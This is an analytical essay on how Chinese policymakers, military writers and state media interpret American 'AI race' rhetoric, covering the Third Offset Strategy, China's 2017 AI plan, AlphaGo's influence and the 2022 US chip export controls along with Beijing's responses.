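# How Chinese policymakers read American talk of an AI race, and what it does to escalation and cooperation

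## American talk of an AI race and its readers in Beijing

American officials and the heads of leading AI companies often describe AI development as a race with China. President Donald Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). In a clip that opens Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Interior Secretary Doug Burgum speaks of an "AI arms race" that the United States cannot lose. Race talk, meaning public statements that describe AI development as a contest with China that one side will win, goes mostly to American audiences, namely Congress, voters and investors. But people in Beijing read it too, and sometimes answer within a day or two.

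It is unclear how much talk of an AI race matters. Some scholars fear that it helps cause such a race and makes cooperation on safety harder. But governments may pay attention to a rival's actions and mostly ignore its rhetoric.

### Three claims in one word

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre describe five AI races between the United States and China. Four are races to innovate, to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence services, to bring it into the economy, and to supply the rest of the world with AI technology. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which they want both sides to avoid. American politicians and executives mostly make three claims about the race, each with a different idea of what winning means.

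The boldest claim in American talk of an AI race is that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as capable people, will gain lasting dominance. On this view, an AGI could do the work of AI researchers, so it would help to build a better system, which would help to build a better one still. The leading country might soon have superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, while a rival only months behind fell further back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes some strategists' fear that the leader could then find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a leak-proof missile defence, so that the enemy's nuclear weapons would no longer deter anyone.

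In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both hold that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do.

Critics dispute the claim on different grounds. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the race has no finish line, because no single threshold confers omnipotence and competitors can copy what the leader builds. It notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Neither objection rules the scenario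 out, since both depend on the leader's advantage growing slowly enough for others to respond.

A more ordinary claim is that the race is over markets and technical standards. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, defined winning as a world in which 80 percent of users run on American technology, and losing as one in which 80 percent run on Chinese technology. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens with a "race to achieve global dominance", leans toward this view. Winning in this sense does not require AGI, and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, has dismissed the idea that AGI is imminent as a distraction.

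Some Americans also claim that the side that puts AI into its forces fastest will win wars. In 2019 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, urged technology companies to work with the military because of China's ambitions. The head of Scale AI, a company that has sold AI services to the Pentagon, told a House subcommittee that victory goes to the country that integrates new technology into warfare "most rapidly and effectively". Rendall and colleagues worry more about the pace of this contest than about who wins it, because automated forces leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis and nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count missiles.

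These claims support different policies, so the word "race" alone is a poor guide to what a speaker wants. Someone who expects AGI to be decisive has reason to deny China advanced chips, while someone who measures victory in market share has reason to sell them. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have an incentive to make its own.

### What the speakers want

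Security is a real motive for many of them. The Biden administration's export controls limited the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea, traces these controls partly to officials and researchers who believed that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would keep the upper hand. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied risks to human survival at Oxford. Researchers who founded Anthropic had left OpenAI alarmed at the speed of its progress. People with these beliefs would want export controls whether or not anyone profited.

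Some people do profit from talk of an AI race. According to Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up; one official concluded it was a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI, which pressed for more military spending on AI, won large Pentagon contracts, and the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay arguing that the US needed to beat China to AGI, then soon started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres.

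Lighter regulation is the request that fits all three claims, since any rule can look like a delay. Mark Zuckerberg made this argument about facial recognition to the Senate as early as 2018. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the underlying bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice", which means giving up oversight to gain speed and counting that speed as security. Politicians pick up this language from industry. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that senators repeated a link between American values and companies developing freely after industry witnesses had set it out.

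People who warn of an AI race often both believe the warning and stand to gain from it. Anthropic's support for chip controls fits its founders' stated fears, and the controls would also hold back its Chinese competitors. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025), a literature review, gives most weight to the role of officials and policy writers who treat AI as vital to national security, but also records critics' charge that the narrative serves technology firms and defence contractors. Nobody, including an observer in Beijing, can tell from the speeches alone how much of the talk comes from belief and how much from self-interest.

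### Who reads it in Beijing

"Beijing" refers to many institutions. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan maps the civilian ones and warns that outsiders poorly understand their turf wars. The table follows that map and adds the military, the press and the universities.

| Reader | Part in AI policy | What its public texts can show |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Leads AI diplomacy; its arms control department coordinates | The position China wants foreigners to hear |
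| Commerce ministry | Deals with export controls | Official grievances and threatened countermeasures |
| Ministry of State Security | Foreign intelligence; helps test for cyber weaknesses | The dangers its leaders want other officials to take seriously |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planner; coordinates AI policy across ministries | Development priorities |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Writes and enforces binding AI rules | The risks that the state chooses to regulate |
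| Military academies | Advise the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces | Ideas in circulation among military researchers |
| State media | Carry the party line, with varying authority | The line itself, or the mood that censors allow |
| University advisers such as Xue Lan | Advise on policy and meet foreigners | Arguments open to debate |
| Technology press | Summarises foreign writing for engineers and investors | What the wider AI community hears |

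Sheehan notes that the Chinese officials best able to talk with Americans often hold little power, while more powerful officials often have little experience with foreigners or little interest in dealing with them.

China's economic planners matter here because they see AI in a way that American race talk mostly leaves out. In the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is convinced AI will transform factories, hospitals and schools but is much less interested in a single decisive breakthrough. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) disagrees. It finds AGI in local initiatives from 2020 and AGI-linked targets in the national "AI+" plan of August 2025, and it sees frontier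 breakthroughs and wide adoption as two halves of one policy. Transformer finds no reference to AGI in the same plan. Translation may explain part of this disagreement, since the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean the less dramatic "general-purpose" AI. An official who sees AI as something like electricity will find talk of a finish line strange, and may look for another motive behind it.

### What a Chinese text can prove

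Two official statements from 2026 show the difficulty. In June the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told reporters that contest and rivalry should not dominate AI (Global Times, *AI should not be owned by major countries*, 2026). In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in a magazine for Chinese officials and specialists that AI had become the main arena of global technological competition and a new arena of rivalry among major powers (translated in Cowhig, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). Mao was giving foreigners a public position, while Chen was telling a domestic audience what to guard against. Quoting only one of them could make it seem that China rejects the race or that it has joined it.

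A source's rank helps in sorting such material. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) describes a ranking by authority that the former CIA analyst Alice Miller and the scholar Michael Swaine worked out. Leaders' speeches, ministry statements and *People's Daily* editorials are near the top. Commentaries under the pen name Zhong Sheng, which sounds like "voice of China", rank lower, and articles by individual scholars rank lower still. Miller thinks the *Global Times*, a combative tabloid that Western reporters often quote, has no real authority, although *People's Daily* owns it. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss still finds it useful as evidence of the nationalist pressure that the government permits.

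Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, distinguishes three channels: classified papers, internal papers that circulate within party and state bodies, and open publications. Officials debate in the first two and use open publications to announce what they have agreed, in fixed phrases that lower officials then repeat word for word to show loyalty. Chen's article is full of such phrases. It presents its calls for self-reliance and for mobilising the whole nation's resources as a summary of Xi Jinping's instructions, so they show that a minister is keeping to the party line, but not that his ministry reached these views after reading an American speech.

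Journal articles are weaker evidence of policy but can come earlier. Wang thinks Xi's 2016 call for a "world-class military" very likely grew out of work by air force theorists, who had been writing about a "world-class air force" for several years. An article by a military researcher may therefore be an early version of a policy or one of the many proposals that were never adopted, and outsiders can seldom tell which when it is published.

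*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found mainstream Chinese coverage of AI 2027, an American scenario of a race to superintelligence, that left out the US–China race altogether. This omission is hard to interpret because a cautious writer, a nervous editor or an order from above could each have produced it.

### Four ways to read the same words

Chinese responses to race talk fall mostly into four readings, and they lead to different conclusions about what to do.

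The most familiar reading is containment, the official Chinese term for American policy that Beijing sees as meant to hold back China's development. When Amodei published an essay in September 2026 calling for slower AI development and continued chip restrictions on China, a *Global Times* editorial dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Higher authorities use the same idea. According to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), Chen warned that countries ahead in AI may invoke national security to impose technology controls and monopolise standards. A reader who accepts this view would see self-reliance as the obvious response.

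Others, including some Western critics of Silicon Valley, see the talk of a race as lobbying by American companies. China's commerce ministry has expressed a similar view. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese firms of large-scale distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. In its reply, which appears in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry accused Washington of "binding the interests of individual companies and capital to national security". It also accused the United States of seeking technological hegemony, so it evidently saw no conflict between lobbying and containment, although lobbying calls for less alarm than a national strategy does.

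China's technology press often takes American warnings about AI at face value. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) covers 61 Chinese sources on four Western essays about advanced AI. About 85 percent summarised the essays neutrally, and only 43 percent mentioned US–China competition, though it was a central theme of every essay. Chinese readers therefore often learned about the dangers without the rivalry. Such coverage may reach policy, because Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers summarise foreign debates for regulators. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration have since published a risk framework that includes loss of human control, although that alone does not show where the concern came from.

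Finally, some officials treat America as a model to copy. People in China told Sheehan that the reorganised science ministry is meant to be "the OSTP of China", after the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. When Washington prepared a network of national AI safety institutes in 2024, foreign contacts told the Chinese side that it would need its own institute even to be considered. Ministries competed to control the new body, which ended up as an association of existing organisations. Both cases involve copying offices, and showing that Chinese leaders copied the racing itself would require evidence of new money, new targets or a concentration of computing power soon after the American example.

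### Separating talk from action

Many international relations scholars fear that the United States and China will fall into a security dilemma over AI, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make the other feel less safe, so it responds in kind. For example, a man buys a large guard dog after a burglary, and the family next door, worried for its children, puts up a high fence and gets a dog too. He then begins to wonder what they are planning, though neither household wanted a quarrel. Rendall and colleagues argue that the mere possibility of world dominance through superintelligence could start such a spiral between Washington and Beijing, but they add that China does not yet appear bent on racing.

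Whether American talk of an AI race feeds the spiral may depend on how much it reveals. Cheap talk is a statement that anyone can make without losing anything, so it may carry little information, as when a used-car seller swears that the car runs like new. A costly signal is an act that would be expensive for someone who did not mean it. If the seller offers to pay for every repair in the next two years, the buyer learns much more. A speech about winning the AI race is close to cheap talk, while chip controls are closer to a costly signal because American companies lose sales by them. Promises of cooperation can also be cheap talk. According to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, the Chinese side's question is what cooperation would look like if Washington wants help with safety while it restricts China's access to computing power.

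Any episode raises the questions of what Americans said, what action came with the words, how Chinese readers took them, and what China then did. The accompanying action is the easiest to overlook. Amodei's September essay appeared four days after the distillation accusation, when chip controls were already in force, so an angry reply from Beijing could have been a response to any of the three. Chen's article came out the day after the essay and did not mention it.

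Chinese policies that follow American talk of a race may have other causes too. China's leaders reportedly gave the NDRC its coordinating role in AI after ChatGPT appeared, because the gap with the United States alarmed them. In that case they were responding to a product, and they might have done the same if no American had talked of a race.

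## The Third Offset Strategy and China's 2017 AI plan

In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, then defence secretary, announced an effort, soon called the Third Offset Strategy, to keep American forces technologically ahead of China and Russia. In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, issued a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Some scholars think the American announcement helped bring about the Chinese plan, but much else happened in between, including three White House reports on AI and a computer program's victories over the best Go players in the world.

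### An American strategy and its Chinese critics

An offset strategy uses technology to cancel out an opponent's advantage. Bebber recounts in *A Cyber-Information Operations Offset Strategy for Countering the Surge of Chinese Power* that Hagel pointed to the 1970s, when the United States answered the Soviet Union with stealth, surveillance and networked precision strike. Kania (2017) writes in *Battlefield Singularity*, an early survey of Chinese military thinking about AI, that this time the Pentagon concentrated on AI, robotics, autonomous guidance and big data. The strategy was more than talk, because research programmes came with the announcement.

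Chinese officers and engineers began writing about the Third Offset Strategy almost at once, and some were unimpressed. *Chinese Perceptions of the "Third Offset Strategy"* (Wood, 2016) describes an article by two air force academics, dated the day of Hagel's speech, which argued that the strategy would be expensive and that technology spreads too easily for anyone to keep an edge. Ye Jianjun, a professor at a military academy, called the strategy "Cold War thinking" in a journal belonging to a think tank under the Ministry of State Security. Researchers at a state-owned aerospace company thought that electronic warfare was the core of the strategy, and that Russian jamming of Ukrainian satellite navigation had pushed the Americans towards more intelligent weapons.

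By January 2017 Chinese analysts had published hundreds of papers on the Third Offset Strategy. Fan, a retired senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), sorted the analysts into three camps in *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy* (2017). Some thought the strategy was a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms race on American terms. Others thought it was a hoax to cover American weakness. The rest took it at face value, as an American attempt to stay ahead.

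Fan thought the previous offset strategy had played a role in the collapse of the Soviet economy and that China had learned from this, so he expected Beijing to avoid the trap of tit-for-tat competition and concentrate on the defence technologies it needed most. But he also expected it to spend more on unmanned systems, cyberspace, aerospace and undersea warfare to narrow the gap with American forces, much the same fields in which he said the Americans would compete. Fan was writing in English for a University of California programme with US Army funding, so he may have stressed restraint for his readers' benefit. His list of the strategy's key technologies includes smart weapons and automated unmanned systems but does not include AI by name.

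Kania found more alarm in texts written for Chinese readers. The PLA had been slow to adopt information technology, and its researchers feared that AI would open another "generational gap" with the United States. Some worried about a "technological surprise attack".

### The 2016 White House reports

The Obama administration published two AI reports in October 2016 and a third in December, all with much less about rivalry than Hagel's announcement. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) makes a mostly economic case for more public research money. It argues that private firms underinvest in basic research because others share the benefits, and that total research spending was between a quarter and a half of the best level for growth. The council did want to monitor foreign progress for early warning of important changes. It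 also recommended more international collaboration and named six countries, not including China, with which Washington had already discussed AI. The council thought machines with broad, human-level intelligence were very unlikely within 20 years. The December report, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), dealt with AI's economic effects.

Many Chinese strategists nevertheless took the October reports as a sign that America was making AI a national strategy. Two writers in a Chinese military magazine later treated the civilian research plan, the Third Offset Strategy and a roadmap for unmanned weapons as parts of one military programme. They also dated the Third Offset to 2016. Chinese readers could see a coordinated push in documents that American officials had written for different purposes.

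### What 140 Chinese articles contain

This example comes from the most systematic study of the subject, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University project by Zeng (2025). Zeng searched China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the country's largest academic database, for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, and found 140 from 1988 to 2022, totalling more than 800,000 Chinese characters. Their authors were mainly officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. Zeng reviewed every article and used a Chinese text-analysis program to count words and find which appeared next to "USA".

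The earliest article, written by Qian Xiaojiang in 1988, already used the United States as a benchmark. It described American computer systems for supporting military decisions and urged China to have "some sense of urgency" about studying them. The subject attracted minimal interest until 2015, when the number of articles began to rise quickly, and the rise continued in 2016. Ninety of the 140 articles (64.2 percent) mention the United States, which is named more often than all other countries combined.

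Zeng found two main responses to the United States in these articles, anxiety and imitation. The anxiety usually began with a claim about American intentions. Wang Li, who worked at a state-owned defence electronics company, wrote in 2017 that the leading military powers expected a race in intelligent weapons and had released the Third Offset Strategy to widen the gap with potential opponents. Writers then compared American plans with China's progress, which several thought was slow, and concluded that the state must step in before the gap became too large.

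Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University gave the strongest reason for hurry. In a 2016 article he compared three stages of military modernisation. An army that is behind in mechanisation can catch up by buying equipment, and one that is behind in "informatisation" (linking forces through computers and networks) can catch up gradually, given time and scale. But Hu thought a country that falls behind in AI may stay behind for good, since a war could come before it has closed the gap. A war could also come before a country had bought enough tanks, so his argument holds only if AI differs in some further way, such as giving the leader an advantage that keeps growing or that decides a war very quickly. Hu's conclusion resembles the American fear that whoever is first to AGI will stay ahead for good, although he was writing about command systems, not superintelligence. In the same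 passage he warned against eagerness for quick success.

Anxiety and admiration both led Chinese writers to track American programmes, borrow their vocabulary and recommend Chinese equivalents. Kania notes, for example, that PLA theorists adopted the American distinction between a human "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, and one "on the loop", who only supervises. The distinction also appeared in a Chinese patent for a system that lets one person control several drones. PLA writers also studied Deep Green, a Pentagon project of the mid-2000s that tried to predict the results of a commander's choices.

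Zeng hopes that if Chinese officers copy American weapons ideas, they may also copy American restraint, such as keeping humans in control of nuclear command. This seems possible, but the articles offer more evidence of borrowed weapons concepts than of borrowed restraint. Chinese scholars can also recommend arming and cooperating at the same time. *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, from Fudan University, calls for both stronger Chinese capabilities in intelligent warfare and an international code of conduct.

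The 140 articles are limited evidence. Zeng used only open sources and cautions that they do not represent the Chinese military's official position. According to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, the PLA has not released official guidance on its concepts for "intelligentised" warfare, so there is no public doctrine to check the articles against. People who write about military AI also tend to be enthusiastic about it. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned in 2022 that hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", were rare exceptions. An article may also mention the United States only in a list of foreign weapons. The 64.2 percent figure measures attention, some of which would have gone to the world's strongest military whatever its leaders said.

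Kania and Zeng also disagree about how confident their Chinese sources were. Kania thought in 2017 that the PLA saw China as close to overtaking the United States in AI, while Zeng found writers who mainly hoped to narrow the gap. Kania drew on generals' speeches and official plans as well as journals, which may explain some of the difference. Generals have reason to sound confident when they want to inspire their troops, and engineers have reason to sound worried when they want grants.

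### How much of the 2017 plan was American?

The State Council opened its plan by calling AI "a new focus of international competition". It said the major developed countries were treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and security, and that China must do the same. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan aimed for China to keep pace with advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion).

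Allen and Kania (2017), in *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, thought the plan's policies were so similar to the Obama administration's that its drafters might have had the White House reports on their desks. The table compares the plan with the main October report.

| Subject | White House, October 2016 | State Council, July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
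| Research | Put basic and long-term research first | Give priority to basic research that could transform the field |
| Skills | Teach AI and data science throughout the education system | Start AI courses in primary and secondary schools; train and recruit top researchers |
| Jobs | Study the effects of automation; retrain workers | Study the effects on employment; retrain workers in repetitive jobs |
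| Safety | Develop safety engineering and teach ethics | Assess risks, hold designers accountable and write ethical codes |
| Standards | Support voluntary international standards led by industry | Encourage Chinese firms to help write or lead international standards |
| Armed forces | Keep all weapons within humanitarian law; work with allies on standards | Move civilian AI quickly into command, war-gaming and equipment |

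The two documents are most alike where almost any government would make similar choices. Most expert committees on AI would recommend research, training and some attention to jobs. The documents differ more on the armed forces, and the Chinese plan also has output targets and a long passage on using AI to maintain social stability. These features owe more to Chinese planning than to the White House.

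China's AI efforts also began before the American reports appeared. The Wilson Center (2017) lists a robotics plan from April 2016. A month later the government issued the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (CSET's translation) to carry out a 2015 policy. Kania writes that Baidu's chief executive, Li Yanhong, had been promoting a "China Brain" project since 2015, and suggests that later government plans may partly reflect this lobbying. According to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set its targets.

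Zeng argues that China "swiftly emulated" the American approach, but the evidence that the plan itself did so is mainly the resemblance that Allen and Kania noticed. Nobody has produced testimony from the drafters, and Zeng acknowledges that Chinese AI initiatives go back to before 2016. The White House reports may well have supplied ideas and helped Chinese officials argue for funding, since ministries everywhere cite a rival's spending to justify their own. But China would probably have produced a plan without them.

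### AlphaGo

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, an ancient Chinese board game that many had thought too subtle for computers. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* quotes a description of the "artificial intelligence fever" that followed in China. The PLA held high-level seminars on the match. Kania writes that the PLA was taught its main lessons about AI "not by war but rather by a game", because officers saw Go as a model of command, with the board as a battlefield and the player as a general. The most cited and most downloaded of Zeng's 140 articles is about AlphaGo. Hu Xiaofeng co-wrote it, and in his argument about never catching up he named AlphaGo and Deep Green as his inspirations.

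AlphaGo then beat China's own champion, Ke Jie. Zeng dates this match to early 2016 as well, but Herman points out in *China and Artificial Intelligence* that it took place in May 2017, less than two months before the plan came out. Herman suggests that the defeat galvanised the government. It may have added urgency, but it came too late to have started the process. Premier Li Keqiang had already put AI in the government's annual work report that spring, and the science ministry had decided to make AI a national "megaproject". Lee Sedol's defeat is a more likely trigger, although it too came after the 2015 policy.

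AlphaGo differed from race talk because it demonstrated ability, so nobody in Beijing had to decide whether Google was bluffing. Chinese officers would probably still have held their seminars after AlphaGo's wins even if American officials had said nothing about military superiority. Hagel's announcement, more than a year before the Lee Sedol match, does seem to have shaped what military writers discussed. But its influence on the State Council's largely civilian plan looks small compared with that of AlphaGo, China's earlier programmes and its economic needs. This can only be a rough judgement, because everything happened within three years in a single country.

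### Washington reads the plan

American commentators quickly took the plan as a challenge. Axios headlined its 2017 article "China declares AI war with US". Laskai, in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, wrote of China's "opening salvo in the global race to dominate AI". A New York Times article excerpted by CNAS (2018) compared the plan to the Apollo moon landing. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to this period, and cites an article sponsored by the defence contractor Booz Allen that compared the new contest to the space race.

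The people who translated the plan were more careful. In Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Rogier Creemers called the plan "not a moonshot" and compared it to a list for Santa, with many wishes and little explanation of how to achieve them. He thought Chinese officials were also worried about healthcare costs, traffic and unaccountable civil servants, so it would be a mistake to see the plan merely as a ploy for world domination. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought the science ministry was losing influence and hoping AI would keep it relevant. Kania, another of the translators, put more weight on international competition and the plan's military uses.

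Washington's reading had some basis. The State Council said it wanted to lead the world in AI and to move civilian AI into the armed forces quickly. But it also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, algorithms and high-end chips, and it promised to work with other countries on safety. American accounts could make the threat sound closer than it was. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, Allen wrote that China had announced it would lead in AI technology by 2025, but the plan's goal for that year was a world-leading level in only some technologies and applications. The dispute was still going on in April 2026, when Chan (2026) told a House committee that China's policymakers were not aiming for AGI.

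Americans also used the plan in domestic political arguments. Allen and Kania criticized the Trump administration for seeking to cut AI research at the National Science Foundation by 10 percent and leaving more than 70 of 100 posts empty in the White House science office. They argued that China was carrying out the policies that Washington had abandoned. Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, who later led the National Security Commission on AI, warned that America's unchallenged technological supremacy was over. A December 2017 commentary from the same think tank, CNAS, was titled *China Is On a Whole-of-Nation Push for AI. The US Must Match It*.

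In 2019 Robert Work and Greg Grant recast the Third Offset Strategy as a way to disrupt an offset strategy that China had been pursuing against the United States for decades, according to The Diplomat's *Is China Pulling Off Its Own 'Offset' Strategy?* (2019). Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was the main architect of the Third Offset Strategy. Wang Li had used the American strategy to argue that China urgently needed to catch up.

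## The 2022 chip export controls and the talk of keeping a lead

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created in 2018 and Eric Schmidt chaired, published its final report, whose central message was that the United States "must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China" (Washington Times, 2021). In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the country needed the largest possible lead in certain technologies. Three weeks later the administration cut China off from the most advanced AI chips. Hagel's Third Offset Strategy had included research programmes that might produce results years later, but the 2022 controls took effect within two weeks and cost American companies sales.

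### From "a couple of generations" to the largest possible lead

NSCAI's *Technology Protection*, a chapter of its final report, proposed using export controls both to keep dangerous equipment from rivals and "to slow competitors' efforts to develop indigenous industries" in sensitive technologies with defence uses. The commission wanted the Netherlands and Japan to join the United States in normally refusing to let China buy advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. For AI chips, it proposed much milder measures, namely reporting requirements and controls on particular uses, so that American chips would not aid human rights abuses. It warned that too much protection could stifle American innovation. According to South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*, it also warned against a broad technological decoupling from China.

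Some of the people who designed the later controls came from the same policy circles. Transformer traces key work on those controls to a small group that included Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both took technology posts in Biden's White House.

On 16 September 2022, Sullivan addressed the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* (2022), he described the old policy as a "sliding scale" on which America needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He now said that for advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

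Under the earlier sliding scale, the limit on what China could buy rose as American technology improved, so a Chinese company could expect to buy in a few years what it could not yet buy. If the aim is instead the largest possible lead, no gap is wide enough, and any Chinese progress becomes a reason for tighter controls.

Sullivan also praised the controls on Russia, which he said had forced the country to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. He called export controls "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries. He then described a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership". He did not name China in this passage or use the word "race", but his audience almost certainly understood that he meant China.

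### What the controls restricted

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule dated 7 October. Sellers needed a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, or computers containing them, and officials would normally refuse it. The rule also covered certain chips that foreign factories made with American technology, and parts for Chinese supercomputers.

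The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists separate limits on chipmaking equipment. Suppliers needed a licence to equip any factory in China that made logic chips of the 16 or 14 nanometre generation or newer, working memory of 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. (A smaller number of nanometres generally means a denser, more advanced chip.) Officials would normally refuse the licence if the factory had a Chinese owner, and would decide case by case if it belonged to a multinational. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories develop or make chips, even if they sold the factories nothing.

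The bureau justified the controls on military and human rights grounds. Its officials wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions and to track its own citizens. They also cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, which made a line from the State Council's 2017 plan part of the legal case for the controls. The controls covered the whole country because, the officials said, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces, known as "military-civil fusion", made it hard to tell who would end up using a chip. As a result, the controls also restrict civilian users, such as an internet company that wants to build a chatbot.

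The controls were a costly signal. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a commentary from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University, reports that China's share of revenue at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has since fallen from more than 20 percent to about 5 percent. But the American government might have accepted this cost whether it was worried only about missiles or wanted to keep China's whole economy behind, so the cost does not show which aim it has.

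### Containment behind a security argument

Chinese officials immediately interpreted the controls as an attempt to hold China back. On 8 October, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that Washington was abusing export controls to "maintain its sci-tech hegemony" and could not hold back China's development (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 8, 2022*, 2022). The English-language state newspaper China Daily (2022) carried comments describing a "systematic push to contain China's rise in technology". The commerce ministry added that the measures hurt American exporters as well as Chinese companies (Asia News Network, *China strongly rebukes US' chip export controls*, 2022).

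Mao did not mention Sullivan's speech in her answer, and she would have objected to the controls even without it. But when a reporter quoted Washington's aim of "maintaining an enduring competitive edge" over China in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 13, 2022*, she criticized a Cold War, zero-sum mentality. In March 2023, Xi Jinping told political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were containing and suppressing China in every way.

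Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, writes that people in China still widely see "a strategic intent to contain China's development" behind the American security argument. Xiao, who works on international security at Tsinghua University, thinks AI makes such suspicion worse than other technologies do, because nobody can easily verify what a rival intends to do with an AI system.

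American statements gave Chinese readers grounds for this interpretation. The NSCAI had openly recommended slowing China's own industries, and Sullivan had set no limit to the lead he wanted. Both tied this aim to defence, which the Chinese replies tend to leave out. Sullivan's speech probably made the security argument harder to believe, because keeping chips out of missiles does not obviously require the largest possible lead over a whole industry. But this is an inference from the texts, and the controls alone would have done most of the damage to the argument's credibility.

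### A fence that keeps moving

The Biden administration summed up its policy as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on the few technologies that matter most for security. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues in a Guancha.cn interview, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), that the yard grew. Cai thinks the first Trump administration mainly asked which Chinese companies should not get a technology, while Biden's officials asked what limits AI capability in general and then controlled each of those things. The controls came to cover chips, equipment, software and memory.

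The main changes, most of which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes, were these:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on the most powerful AI chips, supercomputer parts and advanced chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | New performance measures that also catch chips Nvidia had redesigned for China; more equipment |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and on more equipment; 140 more Chinese organisations on the blacklist |
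| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing system to stop China from getting computing power through other countries; the Trump administration withdrew it in May |
| April 2025 | A licence requirement for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip for the Chinese market |
| August 2025 | Approval of H20 sales, with 15 percent of the proceeds going to the American government |
| January 2026 | Conditions for selling the more powerful H200 |

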